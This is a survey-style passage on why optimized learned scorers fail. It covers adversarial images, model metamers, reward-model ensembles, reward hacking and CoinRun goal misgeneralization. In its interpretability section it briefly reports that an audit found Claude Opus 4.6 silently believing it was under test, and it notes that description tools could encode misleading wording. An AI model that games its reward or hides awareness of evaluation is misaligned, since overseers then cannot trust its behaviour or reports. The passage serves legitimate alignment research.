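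The discriminator is also an unusual face scorer because engineers keep updating it on the generator's latest images during training. Whenever the generator finds a pattern that wrongly gets a high score, the discriminator is soon trained on that pattern labelled as a fake. One participant predicted that if engineers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the faces would become strange. Hibbard's critics worried about a recognizer that nobody corrects in this way.

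### Three meanings of "most face-like"

The two sides partly talked past each other because "the most face-like image" can mean at least three things.

It can mean the image with the highest classifier score, argmax f(x). Only this meaning fits Soares's worry about an AI that chooses actions by a score. A defender of his reply compared this to trying to write a really good essay, where you care which essay rates highest by your standard of quality, not which is most typical of human essays.

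It can also mean the most probable image under a generative model, argmax p(x). This is a poor guide to quality. The same commenter pointed out that the most probable essay is probably a single word or, if one corrects for length, the same word over and over. A GAN turns a list of random numbers, its code, into an image, and the commenter made the "most probable face" in the dispute by setting every number in the code to zero, the most probable value for each. That face need not be the most probable image, because the generator may turn many other codes into nearly identical images. An all-zero code is also atypical. If a code consists of 512 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, its length as a vector is nearly always close to √512, or about 23, while the all-zero code has length 0. The generator still produced an ordinary face from this code, which is mildly reassuring.

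Finally, one can ask the system, by typing "the most face-like image possible" into an image generator, or by showing a chatbot the noisy optimum and asking whether it is a face. The answer shows what the system has learned about how people use these words, but a system that gives excellent answers could still contain an internal face score that noise can drive up.

Many generators combine the classifier's score with the probability of the image. They favour images for which

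log p(x) + λ · log p(face | x)

is large. The first term measures how ordinary the image is, the second comes from a classifier, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ at zero the classifier has no influence, and with a very large λ the search is nearly the one that Soares had in mind. A critic of his reply, who expected future AI systems to plan in this combined way, reported that turning up the classifier's influence in existing planners gives plans that score higher and are less realistic. He thought that such a planner would fail in another manner. If its recognizer were too weak, it would return the equivalent of an extremely realistic picture of a skeleton when asked for a happy human. The probability term keeps the search away from arbitrary scores, but it does not correct a recognizer that has learned the wrong thing. (Whether real systems maximize their own concepts at all is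 a separate question.)

### Searching CLIP at many scales

The input that an optimizer finds depends on the search method as well as the scorer, so an unrecognizable result can't be attributed to the scorer alone. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) changed only the search and got recognizable pictures with the same scorer.

Their scorer was CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, not to produce images. CLIP converts an image and a text into lists of 512 numbers each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so a vast number of different images must share nearly the same 512 numbers, and most of them presumably don't look like anything recognizable.

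An ordinary search adjusts each pixel separately. Fort and Whitaker instead built the image as a sum of layers of different sizes, from a single pixel up to the full 224 × 224:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Here Pᵣ is a layer with r pixels on a side, resize₂₂₄ stretches it to full size, and tanh keeps the colour values within the permitted range. The search adjusts all the layers at once.

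Building an image as a sum of coarse and fine layers still allows practically any image, because the finest layer could produce any noise pattern by itself. But it changes the direction in which gradient descent moves. In an image of two pixels, p₀ + p₁ and p₀ + p₂, the shared term p₀ belongs to a coarse layer that covers both. If brightening either pixel would raise the score equally, a step of size η raises p₀ by 2η and p₁ and p₂ by η each, so both pixels brighten by 3η. If brightening one pixel and darkening the other would raise the score equally, the two effects on p₀ cancel and each pixel moves by only η, so shared changes happen three times as fast as contrasts. In a full image with many layers, broad shapes gain a much larger advantage over fine speckle.

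With 100 steps of gradient descent, the method produced recognizable images of volcanic eruptions in Iceland and winter nights in Cambridge. Fort and Whitaker also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Searching over plain pixels gave noise-like patterns. The images gained some structure, but no coherence, when they averaged over three CLIP models and, at each step, scored 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise. The images looked natural only when they also added the layers. The layers still needed the shifts and noise to work, but a single CLIP model was enough.

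The same frozen weights therefore produce noise under one search and a picture of a volcano under another, so neither result alone proves whether CLIP has learned what a volcano is. This could happen if CLIP gives high "volcano" scores to pictures of volcanoes and also to a great deal of noise, and a plain pixel search reaches the noise first.

A search guided by CLIP's scores can end up spelling out the requested subject in letters, which looks more like a wrongly learned concept than a badly extrapolated one. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker told their search to avoid images that match the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". A model trained on captioned images could easily learn to reward such images, since a picture of the written word "volcano" does fit a caption about volcanoes. The error is simple to describe, and anyone who knows about it can predict other cases. It is easiest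 to see once the search no longer ends in noise.

### Whose knowledge makes the picture

The volcano may come from the experimenters' knowledge of what natural images look like and not from CLIP's, because they designed the search to favour such images.

Some of the natural look of an optimized image comes from how the search is set up rather than from the scorer. In natural images, broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones, and power falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency (how fine the pattern is). Fort and Whitaker found the same slope in a generated image and took it as a sign that their search leads to natural images. But a search that changes broad patterns fastest would push any picture some way towards that slope, whatever the scorer. They also added style instructions, such as "octane render" and "volumetric lighting", and a penalty on "multiple exposure". Some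 CLIP models generated poor images, and Fort and Whitaker could not find out why.

The experimenters' layers, shifts and noise favor smooth images in general, but they contain no information about volcanoes. The search for Cambridge used the same ones, so the difference between the volcano and the winter street must come from the caption and CLIP's response to it. A useful check would be to run the same search against an untrained network, which should produce smooth images with no recognizable subject.

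Plain pixel search is no more neutral. It starts from noise, treats every pixel as independent and changes fine speckle as readily as broad shapes, so choosing it also determines which high-scoring images turn up first.

The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that CLIP's scores alone keep a search among natural images. An engineer who plans to search for images that CLIP scores highly has to add some other way to keep the search there, and may not know how to do the equivalent for other kinds of input.

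### Images that also change people's judgments

A better way to answer the objection is to keep the search fixed and vary the classifier. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, did this with four versions of the image network ResNet50. One had ordinary training. The other three had adversarial training, in which a program alters each training image to mislead the current network, and the network then has to learn the image's original label. The maximum size of the alterations was 1, 3 or 10, depending on the version.

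These sizes are L2 distances between images whose colour values run from 0 to 1. Two ordinary photographs from ImageNet are typically about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance is about 388. Gaziv and colleagues let their search move an image by up to 30. A move of 30 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by about 8 per cent of its range, and random changes of this size do not affect what people see.

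They recruited 119 people through an online marketplace. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds before the person chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog, bird and crab. Alterations found using the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With alterations found using the network trained at size 3, about 90 per cent of the answers no longer named the original category. Changes aimed at a particular category led people to choose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same limit had no such effect. The brief viewing time was not the reason, since pictures shown for up to 800 milliseconds gave much the same results.

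All four networks had the same design, the same nine categories and the same search, so training must explain why the pictures from one network worked on people and those from another did not. An experimenter's knowledge of natural images cannot explain the difference. Premise 1 of the argument from ugly optima therefore depends partly on one way of training classifiers, and a search using other learned classifiers can produce pictures that people recognize.

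The agreement was incomplete. People typically needed a change about twice as large to be misled as often as a separately trained network of the same kind. Pictures from the network trained at size 10 disrupted people's judgments less than those from the network trained at size 3, so more adversarial training did not help. The results from random noise, the usual starting point for ugly optima, are particularly hard to interpret. People chose the target for 70 per cent of these pictures, more than for altered photographs, but the pictures for some categories often looked unconvincing. People had only nine options, so a faint resemblance to a crab was probably enough to make "crab" the best answer.

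Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby routes from one category to another "wormholes". They also bear on the extra premise behind step 3. If a small, well-chosen change makes most people call a picture of a dog a bird, then either the picture has in some sense become a picture of a bird, or people misapply their own concept when a search picks the picture. Everyone grants that people have the concept, so on the second reading, a failure under optimization is compatible with having it. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends this work from people's answers to activity in the visual system.

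### Metamers

Extreme scores do not explain the strange results of these searches, even though all the searches push a score upwards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's internal activity at one stage in response to a natural image, then changed a noise image until it produced nearly the same activity. The result is a model metamer, a different input that the network treats as equivalent. Every later stage also responds in nearly the same way, so the metamer gets about the same score as an ordinary photograph.

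A metamer counted as successful only if its match to the original was far better than that between random pairs of natural images, on three separate measures, and the network put it in the same category as the original. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten standard image networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and ended close to chance, about 6 per cent. The pattern was the same for networks trained without category labels and for two networks that recognize spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier for people to recognize.

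A network can therefore give ordinary scores to inputs that people see or hear as noise. This further weakens the argument from ugly optima, because noise isn't limited to the highest score. If a network's concept includes a lot of noise at every score, most searches that start from noise will end in noise.

Feather and colleagues also tested whether other networks recognized the metamers. As with transfer, a metamer that other models recognize but people don't suggests a wrong concept, while one that only a single model recognizes suggests arbitrary extrapolation. The scorer with three weights has both kinds. Runs A and B both give (0, 4, 0), a strongly curved mouth with no happiness, the same score as the happy person (2, 2, 0), but only run A gives that score to (0, 0, 6.67).

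In the experiment, how well other networks recognized a model's metamers was a good predictor of how well people did. When metamers looked like noise to people, other networks tended to fail on them too, and Feather and colleagues conclude that each model has peculiarities beyond what the task requires. This is evidence for extrapolation failures. Small alterations to photographs, by contrast, often mislead many networks at once. Perhaps networks share errors near the training images, where the same data constrain them all, and diverge further away. But comparing different networks is not the same as comparing copies of one network trained from different seeds. If the peculiarities come from a network's design, they would recur whenever engineers retrained that design, and would then count as stable under the definitions.

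The metamer study also includes a control for the experimenter's knowledge. Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search against AlexNet, an older image network. People recognized more of the resulting metamers, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet, and far fewer than natural images. The smoothness preference helped much less than the layers helped with CLIP, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison. *MAME*, a later method for exploring metamers, explicitly uses human knowledge by taking people's perceptual responses as feedback.

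### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in every image network that Feather and colleagues tried, but training with random changes as large as the adversarial ones did not. The networks that changed people's judgments were also trained adversarially. An optimistic interpretation is that the original classifiers had nearly the right concept and needed only minor corrections.

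The three-weight scorer shows how far that inference goes. Adversarial training minimizes the worst error within a distance ε of each example. For the example (1, 1, 0) with the label 1, that worst error is

|w₁ + w₂ − 1| + ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

because the adversary gains most by pushing the input along the weights. For any ε below √2, the expression is smallest at the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). Like weight decay, adversarial training removes the arbitrary third weight and leaves the wrong concept as it was. Yet the optimum now looks right, because a search for the highest-scoring input of a given length returns equal amounts of happiness and curved mouth, which would look like a happy, smiling person.

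In real image networks it probably does more, because some rival concepts depend on non-robust features, and a network that has to withstand small changes can't rely on those. But a rival concept that depends on something large and visible, such as the shape of a mouth or a green background behind a frog, would remain.

Resistance to attack is also different from agreement with people. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and how often people recognized the metamers, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which could be due to chance. They also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. One had filters to prevent distortion when the network shrinks an image, and the other was modelled on the early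 visual system of primates. The metamers from the network with filters were much more recognizable.

In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, before most of these results existed, Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would keep producing "weird squiggles", special inputs that break the intended labelling, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought a large enough network with enough data would more likely become robust through adversarial training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* counts the wormhole pictures as a clue in Christiano's favour. It also cites an earlier result by Madry and colleagues on handwritten digits, where a search against an adversarially trained network turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by removing part of its loop, as a person might.

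Both results favour Christiano on images, although a gap between people and networks remains, and people still could not recognize some metamers after adversarial training. A reader's comment on the essay raises a difficulty that better results on images would not remove. Adversarial training assumes that anything close enough to a labelled example deserves the same label. A system that searches over possible futures will consider outcomes that are not close to any labelled example, and nobody has a measure of distance under which nearby futures are equally good. The trainers could ask people to judge such outcomes directly, but that would be slow and expensive, and the wormhole pictures suggest that a search can mislead people too.

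## Evidence from reward models and trained agents

A reward model predicts how much people would like a chatbot's answer. Developers use it to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. When it gives a wrong score, they can retrain it, edit the answers it rates or inspect its internal activity to find out whether it extrapolated a concept badly or learned the wrong one. Experiments with agents that learned from rewards also provide evidence, because an agent can skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

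### Training on pairs of answers

Raters usually compare answers instead of marking them. They see a prompt x and two answers, and say which one they prefer. The reward model starts as a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text, plus a small extra layer that turns its internal activity into a score r(x, y) for the answer y. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

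P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. For each pair, gradient descent pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, in proportion to the probability the formula gave the wrong choice. The push is 0.12 if the model already ranks the pair correctly by 2 points, and 0.88 if it ranks the pair wrongly by 2 points.

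The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to a reward model's scores for every answer to one prompt would not change how well it fits the data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this can make the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

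Both failures, as defined, start from a scorer that is nearly right on the training distribution. Reward models meet this condition only roughly. The 3-billion-parameter models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained agreed with raters on 71.4 per cent of held-out pairs of Reddit summaries and 69.2 per cent of held-out pairs of assistant answers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Raters presumably disagree with each other on some of the remaining pairs, but an engineer who finds an error in an unusual answer should still check whether the model makes the same error on ordinary ones.

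### Disagreement between reward models

If a reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers are arbitrary, retrained copies should disagree about those answers. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the preference data, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out pairs of summaries, the accuracy of the largest models had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

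The researchers then used one reward model to select the best of up to 64 summaries and scored its selection with the others. Some drop in score is inevitable, because selection favors summaries that the first model overrates. But models with a different pretraining seed scored the selected summary considerably lower than models that shared the first model's pretraining. Two models with different pretraining selected different summaries from 16 candidates more than half of the time. Agreement fell further when the researchers trained a language model to score highly on one of the reward models and ranked its outputs with all of them.

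The diagnosis therefore depends on which seed the engineer varies. If only the fine-tuning seed changes, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so an accident of pretraining will look like a stable rival concept.

Disagreement between reward models can also mislead. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to the same correct, ordinary answer to the question of who created Superman. Part of that variation may come from meaningless offsets, such as one model adding 100 points to every score, so it may overstate how arbitrarily the models score natural inputs. A better test would measure how much higher each model scores the correct answer than an incorrect one, because the offsets cancel in that difference.

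### Errors that all the models share

If errors differ from model to model, averaging should remove some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models into ensembles of five and used a separate, larger reward model as the judge. When a single reward model chose the summaries, the judge scored the chosen summary higher than the original language model's output 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with five different pretraining seeds.

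Other errors survived the averaging. An assistant trained against an ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists. A language model trained to summarize doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the source. Another, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter and shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

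The preference for length has an obvious rival concept, "longer is better", which fits the labels to some extent because the summaries that raters preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. When the researchers trained a language model against each of the ensemble's five reward models alone, only three of the runs produced as many lists as training against the whole ensemble. The preference for lists might come from pretraining, or from something that usually accompanies lists, such as thoroughness. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push answers into regions where all the reward models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner". The toy networks with overlapping features showed that such a shared error need not involve a rival concept that a person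 could name.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much disagreement can reveal. Suppose that J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and that any offsets are the same for all of them. Let disagreement be the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Then:

variance of the mean score's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

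expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The variance of the mean's error and the disagreement between the models always add up to σ², the error variance of each model. For five models with σ² = 1 and uncorrelated errors, the mean's error has a variance of 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.8 instead, the variance rises to 0.84, about four times as large, while the disagreement falls to 0.16, a fifth of its previous value.

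They also prove that the shared part of the error can't be identified from the scores alone. Suppose five models score an answer one point higher when it is formatted as a list. Lists may make answers one point better, or all five models may overrate lists by one point. The scores are the same in both cases, so the engineer needs an outside judge.

The judge will also make mistakes. If five models have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the judge's errors are independent of theirs with a variance of 0.5, the error in the models' mean score appears to have a variance of 0.7 instead of 0.2 when measured against this judge. The extra 0.5 looks exactly like an error that all five models share. But if the judge has the same bias as the models, the comparison hides a real shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues probably had this problem. Their larger reward model was trained on the same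 preference data as the models it judged, and a language model not trained on those data detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse. Afrin and Shihab recommend two judges whose errors are unlikely to coincide, such as an exact checker and a separate language model.

Some training methods treat disagreement between reward models as a sign of possible error. Banerjee and colleagues penalize a language model more for changing its behaviour where the reward estimates vary a lot. In a simulated choice between three options, this cut the chance of ending up worse than at the start from 39 per cent to 0.15 per cent. But they assume that each estimate is the true reward plus independent noise centred on zero, which excludes shared errors. The method would not correct a bias towards long answers if every reward model had it equally.

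### Changing one attribute at a time

An engineer who suspects that a reward model favours length can pad an answer without improving it and see whether the score changes. If the score rises from 1.0 to 1.4, the model in effect predicts that raters would choose the padded version 60 per cent of the time. If the model has learned "longer is better", padding should raise the score for most prompts, including in copies retrained with different seeds. If the scores for padded answers are arbitrary, they should rise for some prompts and fall for others, and the pattern should change with the seed.

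In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) tried four such edits on test answers. They had a language model add useless length, put harmful words in capitals, repeat harmful phrases or misspell harmful words. They then measured how much less often the reward model picked the better answer of a pair. This comparison avoids deciding how many points an answer should lose for padding, as long as the better answer remains better after the edit. Reward models retrained on examples of their own mistakes lost less accuracy, on average, than ordinary ones.

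Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, set a stricter ideal in which the score does not depend at all on attributes that do not affect quality. Their reward model divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and uses only the first to compute the score. A second predictor is trained to predict the raters' preference from the other part, and training removes from that part any information that helps the prediction. They varied length in mathematical answers and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) in conversations, and report that their model's scores were less sensitive to both.

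This design would not obviously exclude length. If longer solutions win more often in the training data, length helps predict the preference, so training removes it from the second part. Length could then end up in the first part, which sets the score. Yang and colleagues also penalize the amount of information in the first part, and this penalty may be what removes length when length adds little to the other clues.

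Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train a reward model on answers whose quality has been deliberately changed. A language model lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it to ignore everything else, they attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4 per cent overall, and by up to 13.2 per cent on safety and 7.2 per cent on reasoning. These figures measure how often the reward model preferred the right answer, not how much a score changes when only the answer's length does.

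The unrelated question could also serve as a test. If someone asks how to boil an egg, two essays on the French Revolution are equally useless, so a large gap between their scores must come from something other than quality. But such mismatches are probably rare in preference data, so the gap might be arbitrary and only weak evidence of how the model judges essays that do answer the question. Repeating the test with retrained models would help determine whether the gap is arbitrary.

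Rewriting an answer to change one feature usually changes others too. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites are imperfect, and that making an answer clearer may also change its length. The rewriter may also make unrelated changes, such as adding a polite opening sentence, and these may affect the score. One remedy is to lengthen an answer, shorten the result and compare the two rewrites, since both then include the unrelated changes. Reber and colleagues published a method based on corrected rewrites in 2024.

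The attribute may also be relevant to quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, which matters more in a summary than in creative writing. A reward model that favours long stories and short summaries could be right. In their other example, medical experts ask specialist questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn that jargon is good for everyone. Editing out the jargon would show that the reward model prefers it, but whether that preference is an error depends on who is asking.

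They also show why more data of the same kind may not help. If professional topics always come with a formal tone, no analysis of the recorded preferences can separate the two. An engineer can write an informal answer to a professional question and see how the reward model scores it, but only raters can say what score it deserves. For the same reason, the three-weight scorer needed a labelled example of happiness without a curved mouth.

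All of these tests require somebody to think of the attribute first. Pathmanathan and Huang also searched for errors without listing attributes. They took a language model that writes the kind of answers raters prefer and steered it, word by word, towards answers that the reward model scores low. This found good answers with low scores, which random edits and edits based on listed attributes mostly missed. They argue that such errors depend on the particular reward model. If so, a retrained model should score many of these answers correctly, and the errors would be extrapolation failures. Scoring the same answers with a second reward model would test this, much as researchers test whether adversarial examples transfer.

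### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

In the platform game CoinRun, the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin from its normal place at the right-hand end, the agent usually ran past it to the end, but it still avoided enemies and obstacles on the way.

An agent with arbitrary behaviour in the changed levels would probably die or get stuck. Suppose that a level has 20 obstacles and that an arbitrary policy handles each correctly half of the time. It would then finish about one level in a million. An agent that keeps finishing must be choosing its moves by some stable rule, and "get to the right-hand end" predicts them well. The result was also consistent across random seeds, as a stable rival concept requires. (An agent with a mere habit of running right and jumping over things would behave in the same way, but that makes little difference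 to anyone who wants to predict it.)

The agent had two learned parts. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated how much reward was still to come, so the critic was itself a scorer. Langosco and colleagues applied a one-attribute test to the critic, using 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were much higher near the end of a level. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

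So the actor had learned to move right and the critic to assign high value to the wall, although they had trained together on the same levels. Anyone who had inferred the critic's concept from the agent's skilful running would have got it wrong. The same caution applies to a language model trained against a reward model. Its fluent lists show a writing skill it had before that training. That skill can also help it reach an arbitrary peak in the reward model's scores, so we cannot tell from the fluency whether the reward model has a stable rival concept. This is one reason Langosco and colleagues think the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model only labels or scores its inputs.

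The coin also had some influence on the agent, which missed the moved coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. This improvement across many new levels after so few corrective examples fits a wrong-concept failure, because those examples rule out the rival goal in every level.

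Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals depend on an agent's earlier training. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape the agents had never seen.

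An agent's choices were tested for consistency by giving each object a score and predicting each choice from the difference between the two objects' scores, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because it gave the agents only one object to find at a time.

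The preferences also depended on more than the latest goal. Agents relied on shape more than colour, and after the second stage they still somewhat preferred features of the first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. If both goals were crosses, for example, the second stage strengthened the preference for crosses, and the agent learned less about the new colour. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they did not directly test whether another seed would give the same preferences. But a model with few parameters predicted the preferences well from the training history alone, which would be surprising if they were due to the seed.

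Engineers looking for a rival concept should therefore consider earlier stages of training as well as the latest data. For example, a reward model's bias toward lists could come from training that came before the preference data, although nobody has shown that it does.

The consistency test is useless for a bare scorer. A scorer gives every input a number, so if it rates X above Y and Y above Z, it must rate X above Z, even if the numbers are arbitrary. Run A of the three-weight scorer would therefore pass perfectly.

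### Reading internal activity

Engineers would not have to use a reward model's outputs to infer what it has learned if they had a complete account of its mechanism, but they can't count on having one soon. Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards such accounts by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering at Google DeepMind.

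Researchers can translate parts of a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two language models together. The first describes a piece of another model's activity in ordinary text, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which reads out concepts at a network's intermediate layers and filters out spurious ones.

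Lindsey says such tools are useful in practice because recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. A reward model that returns only a number doesn't write down any reasoning. If it overrates a list, a description like "thorough and well organized" from one of these tools would give engineers a rival concept to test.

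The description would not show that the concept caused the score. A language model may represent an answer's length for many reasons, and a reward model built from it may ignore that information. Engineers would have to change the activity that represents the concept and see whether the score changes. They would also have to do this on unfamiliar answers, because tests on familiar ones may not reveal what the network relies on elsewhere, as the experiment with strings of parentheses showed.

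The tool that writes the descriptions is also a learned function, so it can extrapolate badly. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so its two language models could in principle pass information through wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods. But an answer from a strange region may produce activity unlike anything the tool has learned to describe. The tool would still write a fluent description, and an engineer might mistake arbitrary scores for evidence of a rival concept. A poor reconstruction could serve as a warning.

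### Comparing the tests

Each test can give a result that points to the wrong failure, so an engineer would normally combine several of them.

| Test | Extrapolation failure predicts | Wrong-concept failure predicts | Known false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds and score the same unfamiliar inputs | The models disagree | The models make the same error | Offsets between models look like disagreement; shared pretraining or a shared design can produce agreement without a rival concept |
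| Average several models and compare the result with an outside judge | The error shrinks as the number of models grows | The error remains | The judge's own errors can look like a shared error, or hide one |
| Change one attribute and keep quality fixed | The score moves in different directions for different prompts and seeds | The score moves the same way for most prompts and seeds | The edit changes something else as well; the attribute does matter to quality |
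| Add a few training examples that separate the intended concept from a rival | Errors on other kinds of unfamiliar input remain | Errors disappear on many new inputs at once | The new examples also cover the region where the scores were arbitrary |
| Put a trained agent in a changed situation | The agent wanders, gets stuck or fails | The agent skilfully pursues another goal | The skill belongs to a different part of the system from the one under test |
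| Read the internal activity and alter it | No concept regularly accompanies the errors | One rival concept accompanies the errors, and altering it changes the score | The network represents a concept without using it; the tool gives a fluent but wrong description |

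## When the human concept gives no verdict

Several of the tests in the table require someone to judge what score an unfamiliar input deserves. The definitions of the two failures also assume that a correct score exists, because they compare the scorer with an intended concept c(x) that has a value for every x. But some inputs may have no such value. If people's concept of happiness leaves open whether some strange creature is happy, a scorer that classifies it as happy is neither correct nor mistaken.

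### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described such cases in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People who use the word "cat" perfectly well have no rule for deciding whether it is a very odd cat or something else. Waismann called this the open texture of concepts and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over ordinary piles of sand, and they could fix that by agreeing on a number of grains. People have no trouble applying "cat" to ordinary animals, but no definition could anticipate everything that might turn up.

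The human concept can give a clear verdict even on a strange case. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* recalls the story that Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds, and that Diogenes answered by plucking a chicken. Plato added "with broad flat nails" to his definition without considering whether the chicken might be human. The molecular smileys are a similar case, because nobody in the dispute over Hibbard's plan thought they were happy people.

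### Pleasure and satisfied preferences

A concept that people can measure in several ways is especially likely to have no settled meaning in extreme cases. Happiness, for example, can mean feeling pleasure or having one's preferences satisfied. In ordinary lives these go together, since getting what one wants is usually pleasant.

Suppose pleasure and satisfied preferences each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. People who are 1 standard deviation above average in pleasure will, on average, be 0.9 above average in satisfied preferences, give or take 0.44. The gap of 0.1 is small compared with that variation. For people 4 standard deviations above average in pleasure, the expected gap is 0.4, nearly as large as the variation. So using either measure will identify roughly the same people as happy, but often different people as the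 happiest.

Pleasure and getting what one wants can differ much more if someone changes people's lives instead of ranking the lives they already have. An electrode in the brain might give a man intense pleasure while everything he cared about failed. Or a mother might want her son to do well abroad and never hear that he did, so she gets what she wanted but no pleasure from it.

Some philosophers hold that happiness is pleasure and others that it is satisfied preference, so both groups can say whether the man with the electrode is happy. Most people have never had to choose between these views, and their use of the word "happy" may not commit them to either. A scorer trained on their judgments of ordinary lives will still give the man a happiness score.

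### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI, thinks cases where the human concept gives no verdict are central to AI safety. He and Rebecca Gorman call it "model splintering" when features and concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in another. They use "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept across such a break.

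*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay accompanied it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing many deaths. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, but would have to revise the definition again if someone learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues think that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features, so any of them could splinter in this way.

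Some concepts have only one plausible successor. In the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told Daniel Filan that this is common in physics, but that the old concept of temperature has at least two successors. One is the quantity physicists now define through energy and entropy, and the other is how hot or cold things feel to people. A metal bench and a wooden bench in the same cold room have the same temperature in the first sense, but the metal bench feels colder.

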